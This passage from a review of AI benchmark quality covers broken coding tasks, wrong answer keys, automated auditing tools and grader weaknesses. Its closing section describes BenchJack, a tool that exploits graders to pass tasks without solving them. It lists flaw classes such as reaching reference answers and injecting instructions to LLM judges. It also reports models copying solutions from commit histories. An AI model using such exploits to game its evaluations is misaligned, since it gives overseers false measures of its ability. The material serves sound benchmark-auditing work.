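| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
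| Tasks left | 531 (72.6%) | 482 (65.9%) |
| Fewest broken tasks passed at a score of 80.3% | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks broken mainly because the tests are too lenient | 30 | 69 |
| Passes that lenient tests cannot account for | at least 26 | at least 36 |

Lenient tests explain some of the overlap. OpenAI counted a task as broken if its tests checked too little of the requested feature, and such a task is too easy to pass. But there are too few of these tasks to account for all the passes, even if the model passed every one.

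Models can still pass some unfair tasks. If a task's description can be read two ways and the tests accept only one, a model that picks at random will pass half the time. A model may do better by copying the habits of the surrounding code, since the maintainers who wrote the tests probably followed them too. I think this is the most natural explanation for many of the remaining passes.

Models may also have passed over-specific tests from memory. A model needs to remember only one name or message to pass such a test, so memorisation is possible even though no complete recited fixes were found. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's launch material for GPT-5.5 included a note about evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro, and that Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar one. Before it dropped the benchmark in June, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis also found that some models had copied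 solutions from the projects' commit histories.

Outsiders cannot settle how much each explanation contributes, because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. The best model's score on the tasks that the agent-assisted review did not call broken is also uncertain. It could be anywhere from 73%, if the model passed all 200 broken tasks, to 100%, if it passed only 56 of them. OpenAI also had a stake in the outcome. The Decoder reports that in Artificial Analysis's index, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 64 to 84 on the other tests, and that it overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8 once Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark. This stake is a good reason to publish the engineers' labels, though not a reason to think the engineers were wrong.

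### Wrong answers in the key

Exam-style benchmarks have no test code, so their reviewers look for ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers. In an early review, MMLU-Redux, Gema and colleagues re-annotated questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found errors in both questions and answers. In 2026, reviewers turned to much harder exams, where checking an answer can take an expert hours.

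In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult questions from many subjects. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, several models attempted the question eight times, and an internal team weighed the evidence and found that 668 questions needed no change. Two independent teams of experts then proposed repairs for the faulty questions, and the internal team chose or combined them to produce 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, often because nobody available had the right expertise.

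More than 668 questions probably had correct answers, because some revisions changed only the worked solution, which isn't scored, and some uncertain answers may be right. The models' scores give a better estimate, suggesting that the text or answer changed in roughly a quarter of the exam's questions. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on those questions and 10 points on the whole exam, which implies that share if its results on the other questions stayed about the same. Most other models' scores give nearly the same share.

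GPT-5.2's overall score rose from 33.4% to 43.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 40.4% to 48.2%. The seven models with tabulated scores kept their order, but the gap between these two shrank from seven points to five. The original HLE scores were therefore adequate for ranking models, but about ten points too low for judging how close models were to expert knowledge.

Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained no more from the revision than its rivals did. The use of models to propose some of the repairs is a more serious concern. People made the final decisions, but if the answer key shifts towards the answers models tend to give, every model's score will rise. Some corrections are also debatable. One question is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. Test-takers must say how often drafts are accepted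 when the same model does both jobs. The old answer was a rate below 1, because small numerical differences arise on real hardware. The new answer is exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer could defend the old one.

A careful reading can also miss errors that appear when someone tries to solve the problem. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) reports that a mathematician went through the 4,428 competition problems of Omni-MATH twice. The team edited 647 of them and tagged 247 as unsuitable for comparison with a single reference answer. Some of the tagged problems were missing a diagram. For 28 of these, GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to solve them, but one LLM judge marked all 28 replies wrong and another marked 27 wrong. Other problems asked for an estimate, and a judge marked wrong an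 estimate that would have earned 18.44 out of 20 points in the original competition.

One error had the opposite effect. The problem asked for the smallest positive integer that did not appear in a certain competition's papers, which nobody could know without seeing them. GPT-5 gave the right number and received credit, but it may have seen the papers in training.

The team then examined 100 cases in which two LLM judges disagreed about an answer from GPT-5, all on problems that had passed the cleaning. In 14 cases, the problem was flawed. Eleven had wrong or incomplete reference answers, and three had unclear questions. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists (2, 1), (3, 1) and their reverses, but omits (9, 2), which also works because mn − 1 is 17 and m² + n² is 85, or 5 × 17. GPT-5 had given a general condition that covers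 every such pair, and the judge that followed its instructions marked the answer wrong because it differed from the key. The first review had not set out to check reference answers, so these 14 cases reflect its limited scope as much as any carelessness.

### FrontierMath

The most consequential corrections so far may be those to FrontierMath, a set of original math problems that can take a research mathematician hours or days. Its publisher, the research group Epoch AI, initially estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. By October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times and found that each doubling of the number of runs added fewer newly solved problems. Across all the runs it had on file, many models had together solved 57% of the problems.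 Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, Epoch AI estimated that about 20% were error-free but too hard for the models of the time.

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that a later review had found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of them and removed 12. In the main set, Tiers 1–3, the errors affected 128 of 300 problems, so about 57% had been sound. Models had collectively solved the same share eight months earlier. The match may be partly a coincidence, because some faulty problems could still have had usable answers. But a wrong answer key produces the flattening that Epoch AI observed, because a model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong on every run.

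Before the correction to FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on the harder Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. If it failed every faulty problem, it had solved about 87% of the sound ones in Tiers 1–3 and 61% of those in Tier 4. On the corrected version it scored 82.5% and 58.5%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest (2026). The settings of the runs may have differed, but the errors alone could explain a rise of this size. Rankings stayed similar, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes, so here too the errors mostly affected claims about how much models could do.

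Epoch AI keeps nearly all the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems private to prevent contamination, so outsiders cannot check their answer keys. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that one of the few public problems had an error in its text, and that several models had correctly answered the question as written. Anyone with enough mathematics could have spotted that error, but users depended on Epoch AI to look for errors in the private problems.

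### What reviewers miss when they look at failures

Experts are expensive, so auditors often send them the tasks that models fail. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how well this works on ImageNet. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice. According to one of the relabellings, 11.1% of all the original labels are wrong, compared with 61% for the images that all 66 tested classifiers got wrong. Reviewing those images therefore finds more than five times as many label errors per image as reviewing images at random.

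Reviewing only the images on which every classifier disagreed with the key also misses most of the errors. Of those 1,833 images, 61% had wrong labels. That is about 1,100 errors, roughly a fifth of the 5,400 or so in the whole set. On each of the other mislabeled images, at least one classifier gave the same wrong answer as the key.

Guo's result also helps explain why hard benchmarks have so many errors. Their builders often keep only questions that current models fail, as HLE's did, and a wrong answer key makes a model fail as reliably as a hard question does. A stricter filter therefore leaves a larger share of wrong keys among the remaining questions. In Guo's data, that share grew by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of remaining images halved. The same mechanism applies to text questions, though the share may grow at a different rate.

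OpenAI's February audit, like Brand and Denain's search, examined failed tasks, so it could find almost no false accepts. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, asked project maintainers to review patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers would not merge roughly half of them, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Those patches were not necessarily false accepts, because maintainers can refuse working code for its style, and the models had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human programmer would.

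Correcting only the failures pushes scores upwards. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, but 40 of those passes are wrong answers that the tests accepted, and 82 of its 100 failures are due solely to unfair tests. An auditor who reads only the failures will remove the 82 tasks and report 400 out of 418, or 96%. An auditor who reads everything will also fail the 40 wrong answers and report 360 out of 418, or 86%. The first auditor's score is about 10 points too high, a larger error than in the original score of 80%, which was about 6 points too low.

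The choice of model matters too, because removing only the tasks that are unfair to one model gives that model an advantage. An audit of o3's failures can find tests that reject o3's correct answers, but it misses any test that happens to suit o3 and rejects another model's equally good answer. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revision of a benchmark of questions about long documents, has this limitation. It corrected questions that one system had answered confidently but got wrong according to the key. The paper describes these as a "biased slice" and states that the benchmark's overall error rate remains unknown. It also left unchanged about 95 entries where a capable system disagreed with the key but the key could not be proven wrong.

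Auditors could estimate the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark by reviewing a random sample of all tasks, including those that models pass. The sample need not be large. If reviewers found faults in 16 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, the 95% interval for the whole benchmark would be about 9% to 23%. Reviewers could also count false accepts in the same sample if they examined the answers that had passed. Auditors could then spend the rest of their budget on the tasks that models fail, where needed repairs are easiest to find, without mistaking the error rate among those tasks for that of the whole benchmark.

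## Automated audits of many benchmarks

Experts have time to check only a few benchmarks, but a language model can read a task, its tests and its reference solution in minutes, often for less than a dollar. OpenAI used AI agents for part of its review of SWE-Bench Pro, and in 2026 several research groups built tools that do similar work on many benchmarks.

### How a language model audits a task

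Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these efforts, Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. A collector agent takes a benchmark's name and web address and downloads its code, data and paper. It then writes and runs a script that lists every task with its instruction, reference answer and test location. It also leaves notes on how the grading works.

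An auditor agent then examines each task in a fresh session. Its prompt requires it to open every listed file before drawing a conclusion. For each fault, it must give a category, a severity score, the supporting files, an explanation and a suggested repair. Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as the auditor, at an average cost of about $0.60 per task.

The rubric has three categories:

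- Instruction faults are gaps or misleading statements in the task text. One example comes from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. The model has to run an old version of Windows in an emulator and let other programs send it keystrokes. The test sends them through a file at one particular location, which the text never mentions.
- Environment faults are conflicts between the text and the software provided. For instance, a task may tell the model to inspect a project's history with a tool that nobody installed.
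- Evaluation faults are tests that are too strict or too lenient, and wrong answer keys. A question in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, shows Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* and asks what kind of building it was made for. The key gives "royal palace", but he painted it for a convent in Florence.

The severity scale is based on a thought experiment in which five experienced developers see only the task text. A task scores 0 if most of them could reliably produce a solution that passes, or if it is clear but very difficult. A score of 1, a minor fault, means that they could, with deliberate effort, work out what the tests require, but some would choose another reasonable reading and fail. A score of 2, a major fault, means that expertise cannot make up for the missing information, or that the tests check the wrong thing.

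In ABA's static mode, the auditor sees only the task's files. In trajectory mode, it also reads transcripts of earlier attempts and the test output. Wang and colleagues ran both modes on eight benchmarks, and trajectory mode found more major faults on nearly all of them. On average, static mode gave a major rating to 53% of the tasks that trajectory mode rated as major. Wang and colleagues see this overlap as support for static mode, but static mode still missed or downgraded nearly half of those tasks.

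### Results on 168 benchmarks

Wang and colleagues took their benchmarks from recent model releases and from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They audited 34,285 tasks in static mode. The auditor found at least one major fault in 25.7% of them and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

| Domain | Benchmarks | Tasks | Major fault | Only minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
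| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Images and text | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |

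Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to the complexity of the environments and the grading. Mathematics tasks usually have a numerical answer and no software environment, so little can go wrong except the wording, which caused 65% of the major faults in that domain. Safety tasks often require answers with several parts, which an LLM judge marks against a rubric, and 51% of the faults in that domain concerned the evaluation.

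This explains only part of the pattern. Coding tasks have some of the most elaborate environments and tests but the second-lowest rate. Retrieval benchmarks have an even larger share of evaluation faults than safety benchmarks, but less than half the rate of major faults.

The choice of benchmarks probably matters too. The coding group includes benchmarks that people had already cleaned up, such as SWE-bench Verified, where static mode found major faults in only 21 of the 500 tasks. In the safety group, four of the 22 benchmarks had major faults in at least 88% of the tasks audited. A rate that high suggests either that all the tasks share a single fault, such as a bad grading script, or that the benchmark does not suit the rubric. Without those four benchmarks, the safety group's rate would be about a third.

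### Cross-checking the parts of a task

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, look for faults in the form of contradictions between four parts of a task: the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and the environment. Their tool, BenchGuard, gives a model all four in one prompt with a fixed procedure. The model:

1. works out what the instruction requires;
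2. traces the reference solution line by line and compares it with the instruction;
3. does the same for the grading script;
4. looks for missing or contradictory requirements, ignoring details that an agent could discover by opening the data files;
5. checks file paths, software and resources;
6. merges findings that a single repair would resolve, and splits those that need separate repairs.

Two examples come from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks from several sciences. In one, the instruction names the file ecg_1000hz.csv, but the reference solution reads bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv. In the other, the instruction specifies a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text, but the grading script searches for the drug's name, "Foscarnet". In both tasks, a model that follows the instruction fails. Several rounds of expert review had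 missed both faults, perhaps because each part of the task looks reasonable when read alone.

ScienceAgentBench's creators confirmed 12 faults, including these two. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 10 of the 12. This is weak evidence of how many faults BenchGuard misses, because the 12 came from BenchGuard's own audit.

A better test uses 50 tasks from BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had revised 17 of them, and Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 faults. Opus 4.6 identified 13 of these exactly, and five models together identified 20. The experts worked independently of BenchGuard, although the revised set came from Phylo, a company that Tu and some colleagues are affiliated with.

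The five-model audit of BixBench cost $14.38 and produced 383 findings for someone to read. Of the 272 that matched no expert revision, Tu and colleagues considered only 24 to be strong evidence of a fault, and these concerned five tasks. Sorting them took less than an hour. In one task, the reference solution drops two samples, which the instruction does not mention. All five models flagged this, but the expert revision did not correct it.

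COBA, the tool described in *AgentSuite* (2026), applies a similar cross-check to agent benchmarks. It compares the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules, using both fixed rules and review by a language model. *AgentSuite* reports close agreement between COBA and expert reviewers.

### Three audits of Terminal-Bench 2

Human reviewers spent an average of about three hours on each Terminal-Bench 2 task before its release, and an AI agent tried to cheat on each one. Three later audits still found many faults in the tasks, though they did not always find the same ones.

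*Every Benchmark is Broken* describes an audit that Gabor carried out alone. Gabor gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and had it rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the requirements. It rated 15 tasks 3 or lower. Gabor checked those 15 ratings by hand, confirmed ten, judged two mistaken, and lacked the expertise to judge the other three.

The fix-git task, in which an agent has to recover lost changes to a website and merge them, received the lowest rating. The finished files were also in a folder the agent could read, and the tests checked only the files' contents, so an agent could pass by copying them. Gabor also mentions a task whose prompt refers to "stealing" a neural network. OpenAI's content filter rejected the prompt, so the model never properly attempted the task.

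The maintainers' own audit of Terminal-Bench led to version 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. One agent gathered each task's files, records of earlier attempts and user complaints. Another classified the fault and proposed a repair. A verifier agent then challenged the diagnosis and ran the reference solution, and the maintainers decided what to change.

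In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instruction did not match the tests. Eight tasks had environment faults, such as too little memory. Twelve had drifted, meaning that a software package, website or other outside resource had changed since the release. Drift is hard to spot by reading a task's files, because the files have not changed. Cheaper auditor models often differed on which tasks had drifted, so Buchanan and colleagues relied on running the reference solution to see whether it still passed.

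The third audit, Wang and colleagues' trajectory-mode run of ABA, found several faults that the maintainers had not repaired, but it missed the leftover files in fix-git. Gabor had found those files by asking a narrower question about test coverage. An auditor's prompt therefore affects what it finds, and a clean result from one tool does not rule out faults that another would catch.

Some auditors use models' results to find questions that may be faulty, without reading the tasks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of answers. If strong models miss a question more often than weak ones do, its answer key may be wrong. Land applied the method to the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Of the questions it flagged, 81%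 had wrong or subjective labels, compared with 3% of the others. The method needs results from many models, so it cannot check a benchmark before release.

### How often the auditors are right

Researchers have compared these tools' findings with maintainers' repairs, expert revisions and their own manual checks. In the table, a finding counts as correct only if it identifies the same underlying fault or a reviewer fully agreed with it.

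| Auditor | Compared with | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA, trajectory mode | 21 faults that maintainers repaired in Terminal-Bench 2 | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| ABA | 24 faults that experts revised in BixBench | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| BenchGuard, best single model | The same 24 faults | 54.2% | 38.7% |
| ABA, static mode | Hand check of 56 major findings | – | 73% |
| Buchanan and colleagues | 28 tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 71.4% | 57.1% |
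| Buchanan and colleagues | Hand check of 34 tasks from Harbor-Index | – | 86% |

The precision figures based on lists of known faults are probably too low, because a real fault that is missing from the list counts as a false alarm. ABA flagged 11 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks that were not on the maintainers' list. Wang and colleagues checked seven of those tasks, on which ABA had reported 11 findings, and fully agreed with eight of the findings.

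The 66.7% recall may be too high. Wang and colleagues left out four repaired tasks because the repairs concerned things like memory limits, which their rubric does not cover. ABA had no matching findings for those tasks, and counting each as one missed fault would lower its recall to 56%. AI agents also helped produce the maintainers' list, having first identified half of the 28 tasks repaired in version 2.1. Auditors built on similar models are likely to find and miss the same faults.

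The 73% figure comes from reviewers' checks of major findings from 12 well-known benchmarks. The reviewers at least partly agreed with 91% of the findings. The sample is small, so the 95% interval around 73% runs from about 60% to 83%. The reviewers also saw only flagged tasks, which may have made them too ready to agree. In trajectory mode on SWE-bench Verified, they fully agreed with 23 of 25 major findings, so transcripts may improve precision as well as recall.

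Harbor-Index, a collection of tasks from many benchmarks, provided a better design because its developers reviewed all 34 randomly chosen tasks, whether or not Buchanan and colleagues' agents had flagged them. They confirmed 12 of the 14 flags (86%), a rough estimate given how few flags there were. They also found faults the agents had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers. Domain experts might have caught both.

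### What this implies for the 25.7%

False alarms make the share of faulty tasks look too high, and missed faults make it look too low. To correct for both, multiply the flagged share by the precision and divide by the recall:

0.257 × 0.73 ÷ 0.667 ≈ 0.28

If the precision found in the hand check held for all tasks, a reviewer would confirm a major fault in about 19% of them. Allowing for missed faults raises the estimate to about 28%. ABA's total may therefore be roughly right, because its false findings and missed faults nearly cancel out. This calculation is rough because the precision applies to findings, and one task can have several.

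The recall is the weaker of the two inputs because it comes from trajectory mode on one benchmark, whereas the 25.7% comes from static mode, which tends to find less. OpenAI's engineers judged at least 82 tasks in SWE-bench Verified to be faulty, and ABA's 21 static-mode flags could cover at most 26% of them.

Some of that difference comes from how serious a fault must be before each group counts a task as broken. On SWE-Bench Pro, ABA found major faults in 11.6% of tasks, compared with OpenAI's estimate of about 30%. Adding the tasks with only minor faults brings ABA's figure to 31%. OpenAI may have counted many of these tasks as broken, since a minor fault can still make a reasonable solution fail. The two lists may also contain different tasks.

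The comparison between domains is even less certain, because none of the 12 hand-checked benchmarks came from safety or medicine, the two domains with the highest rates. If precision were 90% in mathematics but only 50% in safety, the confirmed rates would be about 12% and 21%, and the gap between the two domains would shrink from 29 points to nine. ABA's results justify checking safety benchmarks closely, but they do not establish that 42% of safety tasks are broken.

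### Does removing flagged tasks correct the score?

Wang and colleagues also recalculated leaderboards without the tasks that trajectory mode flagged. Average scores rose by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2. They conclude that faulty tasks severely distort measurements of what models can do.

The rise alone does not show this, because dropping tasks that models fail raises an average whether or not the tasks are faulty. Suppose a filter removes a share r of the tasks, and a model passes a share a of the removed tasks and a share b of the rest. Its score then rises by

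r × (b − a)

The formula depends only on how much harder the removed tasks are for the model. For example, a model that passes 396 of 500 tasks scores 79.2%. If someone deletes 50 fair but difficult tasks that it failed, its score rises to 396 out of 450, or 88%.

The best system on SWE-bench Verified scored 79.2%, or 90.8% without the flagged tasks. The recalculated scores on that leaderboard are about a quarter of a point apart, which implies that roughly 400 tasks remained. If so, the system had passed only about a third of the removed tasks. Either unfair tests or ordinary difficulty could explain such a low pass rate. When Wang and colleagues removed only the tasks with major faults, the system gained 4.9 points instead of 11.6. More than half of the rise therefore came from tasks with only minor faults, which the rubric defines as solvable by a competent developer.

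In an appendix, Wang and colleagues test a related objection, that the auditor might simply label failures as faults in trajectory mode because it can see which tasks an agent failed. If so, the additional major faults it flags in that mode should fall almost entirely on failed tasks. They grouped tasks by whether the agent had passed and whether the auditor had flagged a major fault. On most of the benchmarks, the auditor flagged about as many passed tasks in trajectory mode as in static mode, or more.

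This is reasonable evidence that the auditor does more than copy the test results. But the test does not address the effect of dropping hard tasks. Even an auditor with perfect precision would tend to flag tasks with low pass rates, and removing fair tasks with the same pass rates would raise the average just as much.

Repairing flawed tasks and rerunning the models gives a better answer than removing the tasks, because a model then gets credit only for what it can solve. Buchanan and colleagues did this with 19 combinations of model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1. The average pass rate on the 28 repaired tasks rose from about 35% to 48%, which adds roughly four points to the whole benchmark score. That is less than half the 9.6-point gain Wang and colleagues got by removing tasks, though the two studies used different systems and flagged different tasks.

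The individual tasks show why the two methods differ:

| Task | Pass rate before repair | Pass rate after repair |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5% | 80% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0% | 53% |
| train-fasttext | 5% | 3% |
| overfull-hbox | 53% | 37% |

In polyglot-c-py, the test failed any solution that left an extra file in the source folder, a rule the task description did not mention, so models that had solved the task were marked as failing. The train-fasttext task also had a faulty test, but models still failed after it was repaired, so removing the task would have hidden a real weakness. In overfull-hbox, a broken set-up left the test without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong answers. Pass rates fell on ten of the 28 repaired tasks, although some of the small drops may be due to chance.

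The effect of the repairs also varied between models. Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's scaffold gained about 12 points, while the two weakest systems scored lower than before. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak models could seldom solve them even when the tests were fair. No system moved more than three places in the ranking. After repairs to ScienceAgentBench that began with BenchGuard's findings, four of five reported scores rose, by up to 2.0 points, and one fell by 1.9.

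Removing tasks can also lower scores. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped tasks that all the latest models solved in all five attempts, because those tasks no longer distinguished between models. A model that had passed them all will score lower on the new version even though it is no worse. The maintainers now number versions so that users can tell when they need to rerun their models.

The main difficulty in repairing tasks is that models must be run on them again. A benchmark maintainer who replied to Gabor's article noted that agent tests are slow to run and that companies often withdraw old models. Removing tasks requires only the existing results, so it may be the only option for a withdrawn model. In that case, it helps to publish the model's scores both with and without the flagged tasks. If the faults only made correct answers fail, and the repaired tasks would be no easier than the rest,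 the corrected score should lie between these two scores.

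## Tests that try to score without doing the task

Expert reviews and automated audits look for faults by reading tasks and answers. An auditor can also submit work that deserves no credit and see whether the grader gives it any. If the work passes, the grader has made an error, and the auditor doesn't need an expert to judge the answer. These tests use anything from an agent that does nothing to software that attacks the grader.

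### An agent that does nothing

The simplest test is to run an agent that stops immediately. It should score zero, and any task it passes has a grader that gives credit for doing nothing. The test costs almost nothing because it doesn't need a model.

An agent that does nothing can pass some tasks in TAU-bench, which tests how well a model serves the customers of an airline and a shop. The model can look up and change records in a database but has to follow the company's rules, and some requests break those rules. If a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, for example, the model should check the ticket and refuse. The grader compares the final database with the correct one and, on some tasks, also checks the model's replies for required text. When the model should refuse, the correct database is the unchanged one, which is also what an agent leaves by doing nothing.

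*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks. Because the do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, its score stays at 38% even if a task counts only when every one of several attempts succeeds, a rule that lowers the score of any agent whose results vary.

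*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) repeated the test on the retail tasks and found that an empty run passed 5 of 115, or about 4%. In further checks, the grader correctly passed a record of a successful run and failed two altered copies, one with a wrong database entry and one with a wrong answer. However, it could not tell a justified refusal from doing nothing.

Zhu and colleagues describe the 38% as an overestimate of performance, but it would be wrong to subtract 38 points from every model's score, because a model that checks the ticket and refuses for the right reason deserves to pass. The GPT-4o agent scored less than 38%, so it must have failed some tasks that need no action, perhaps by making changes it should have refused. To distinguish justified refusals from inactivity, the grader could check that the model looked up the ticket and told the customer why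 it refused.

Another simple test is to run an agent that outputs a benchmark's whole database. Some TAU-bench tasks require a piece of text from the database, and the grader accepts any reply that contains it. Such an agent scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks.

A capable model can also get credit by accident for work it didn't do. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a model that was asked to summarise a chapter but stopped after reading the file. The transcript showed no attempt to cheat. The harness marked the missing summary as invalid but still gave it a perfect score.

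Few benchmark developers publish a result for a trivial agent. Of the ten benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, had such a result, and it came from a search engine. Safety tests may need a different trivial baseline, since a model that refuses everything can look perfectly safe.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The do-nothing baseline is one item on Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they drew from 17 benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. The checklist separates two conditions:

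- Task validity holds if an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure.
- Outcome validity holds if the grader passes a result if and only if the agent completed the task.

If both conditions hold, passing the test is evidence of the ability. A third part of the checklist covers reporting, such as whether developers publish baselines and estimate the effect of known flaws.

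Seven of the ten benchmarks failed on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. These counts treat minor and serious faults alike, because one missed item is enough to fail. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, failed on task validity only because its prompt did not give the versions of important tools. The two conditions can also be hard to separate. Zhu and colleagues introduce TAU-bench as an example of poor task validity, but in their item-by-item assessment they give it full marks for task validity and list the fault under outcome validity.

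KernelBench tests how well models write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. It compares each kernel's output with that of a correct program on random inputs, but it varies only the numbers in those inputs, not their shape or memory layout. Some inputs can't reveal an error. For example, the function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a kernel that always returns zero would pass a test with only negative inputs.

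To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of generated kernels and write tests that would expose them. They checked the tests by hand and ran them on a large set of kernels that the company Sakana AI had generated. The tests showed that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. In the talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, Kang (2025) said instead that 31% of the kernels KernelBench had passed were wrong. The two statements agree only if KernelBench had passed every kernel in the set. If it had passed half of them, for example, an error of 31 points would mean that 62% of the passes were wrong.

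For SWE-bench Verified, the checklist paper relies on *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which looked for wrong patches that pass the benchmark's tests. Audits of failed tasks miss these. *UTBoost* used GPT-4o to write extra tests for each task, at an average cost of $1.60, and ran them on the human fix and on patches that had already passed the original tests. If a patch and the human fix behaved differently, two people with software testing experience decided whether the original tests had been too weak.

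One weak test came from the plotting library seaborn. A function that fits curves had to handle missing data in either of two columns, but the original test only removed values from both columns at once. One company's patch passed that test but gave an error when only one column had missing values.

The extra tests showed that the original tests were insufficient for 26 of the 500 tasks. Yu and colleagues also repaired the software that reads the test logs, and with both changes they found 169 wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had passed. If those patches came from the 45 leaderboard entries they examined, each entry had about four undeserved passes on average, which raised its score by less than one percentage point. Even so, 11 of the 45 entries changed rank, because many scores were so close together.

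Other faults lowered scores. In OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a desktop computer, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this reduced a leading open-source agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points.

Developers can also use the checklist before release. Zhu and colleagues applied it to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites with known weaknesses. For one kind of attack, the grader searched a log for signs of an attempt but didn't check whether the attack had worked. Correcting this check alone removed an overestimate of 32.5 points. Agents passed another kind so consistently in trial runs that the researchers suspected a fault, and they found a shortcut in the set-up. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) also reported its own benchmark against the checklist. A separate agent calculates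 that benchmark's scores on data that the tested agent cannot reach.

### How BenchJack attacks a benchmark

A checklist can miss flaws that the person filling it in doesn't notice. Zhu and colleagues recorded no vulnerabilities in SWE-bench Verified and called its evaluation process secure. The following year, an automated attacker passed all 500 of the benchmark's tasks without fixing any bugs.

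The attacker was BenchJack, a tool that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, developed at the University of California, Berkeley. It directs a coding agent, Claude Code in their experiments, through three stages:

1. Reconnaissance. The agent finds the scoring code, lists every task and maps the points where the tested model's output reaches the grader.
2. Flaw scan. It searches for known classes of flaw, with help from conventional code-scanning tools, and records the location, severity and affected tasks for each one.
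3. Exploit construction. It writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks, runs it and improves it.

In the third stage, BenchJack must start the benchmark in the official way and leave its code unchanged before the run, because anyone who can edit the grader beforehand can get a perfect score. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during an ordinary test.

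Wang and colleagues derived eight classes of flaw from earlier cases of reward hacking:

- The agent and the grader share an environment.
- The agent can reach the reference answers.
- The grader runs text from the agent as code.
- Text from the agent can act as instructions to an LLM judge.
- The grader accepts loose text matches.
- The scoring logic skips a check or gives a pass by default.
- The grader trusts results that the agent could have altered.
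- The agent has permissions that the task does not require.

They also turned these classes into a 30-question checklist for benchmark developers. For one item, developers run an empty agent on every task and treat any score above zero as a flaw in the scoring logic.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and wrote a working exploit for each benchmark. The exploits passed 90% to 100% of the tasks on nine of them. On AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task, the exploit passed 300 of 903.

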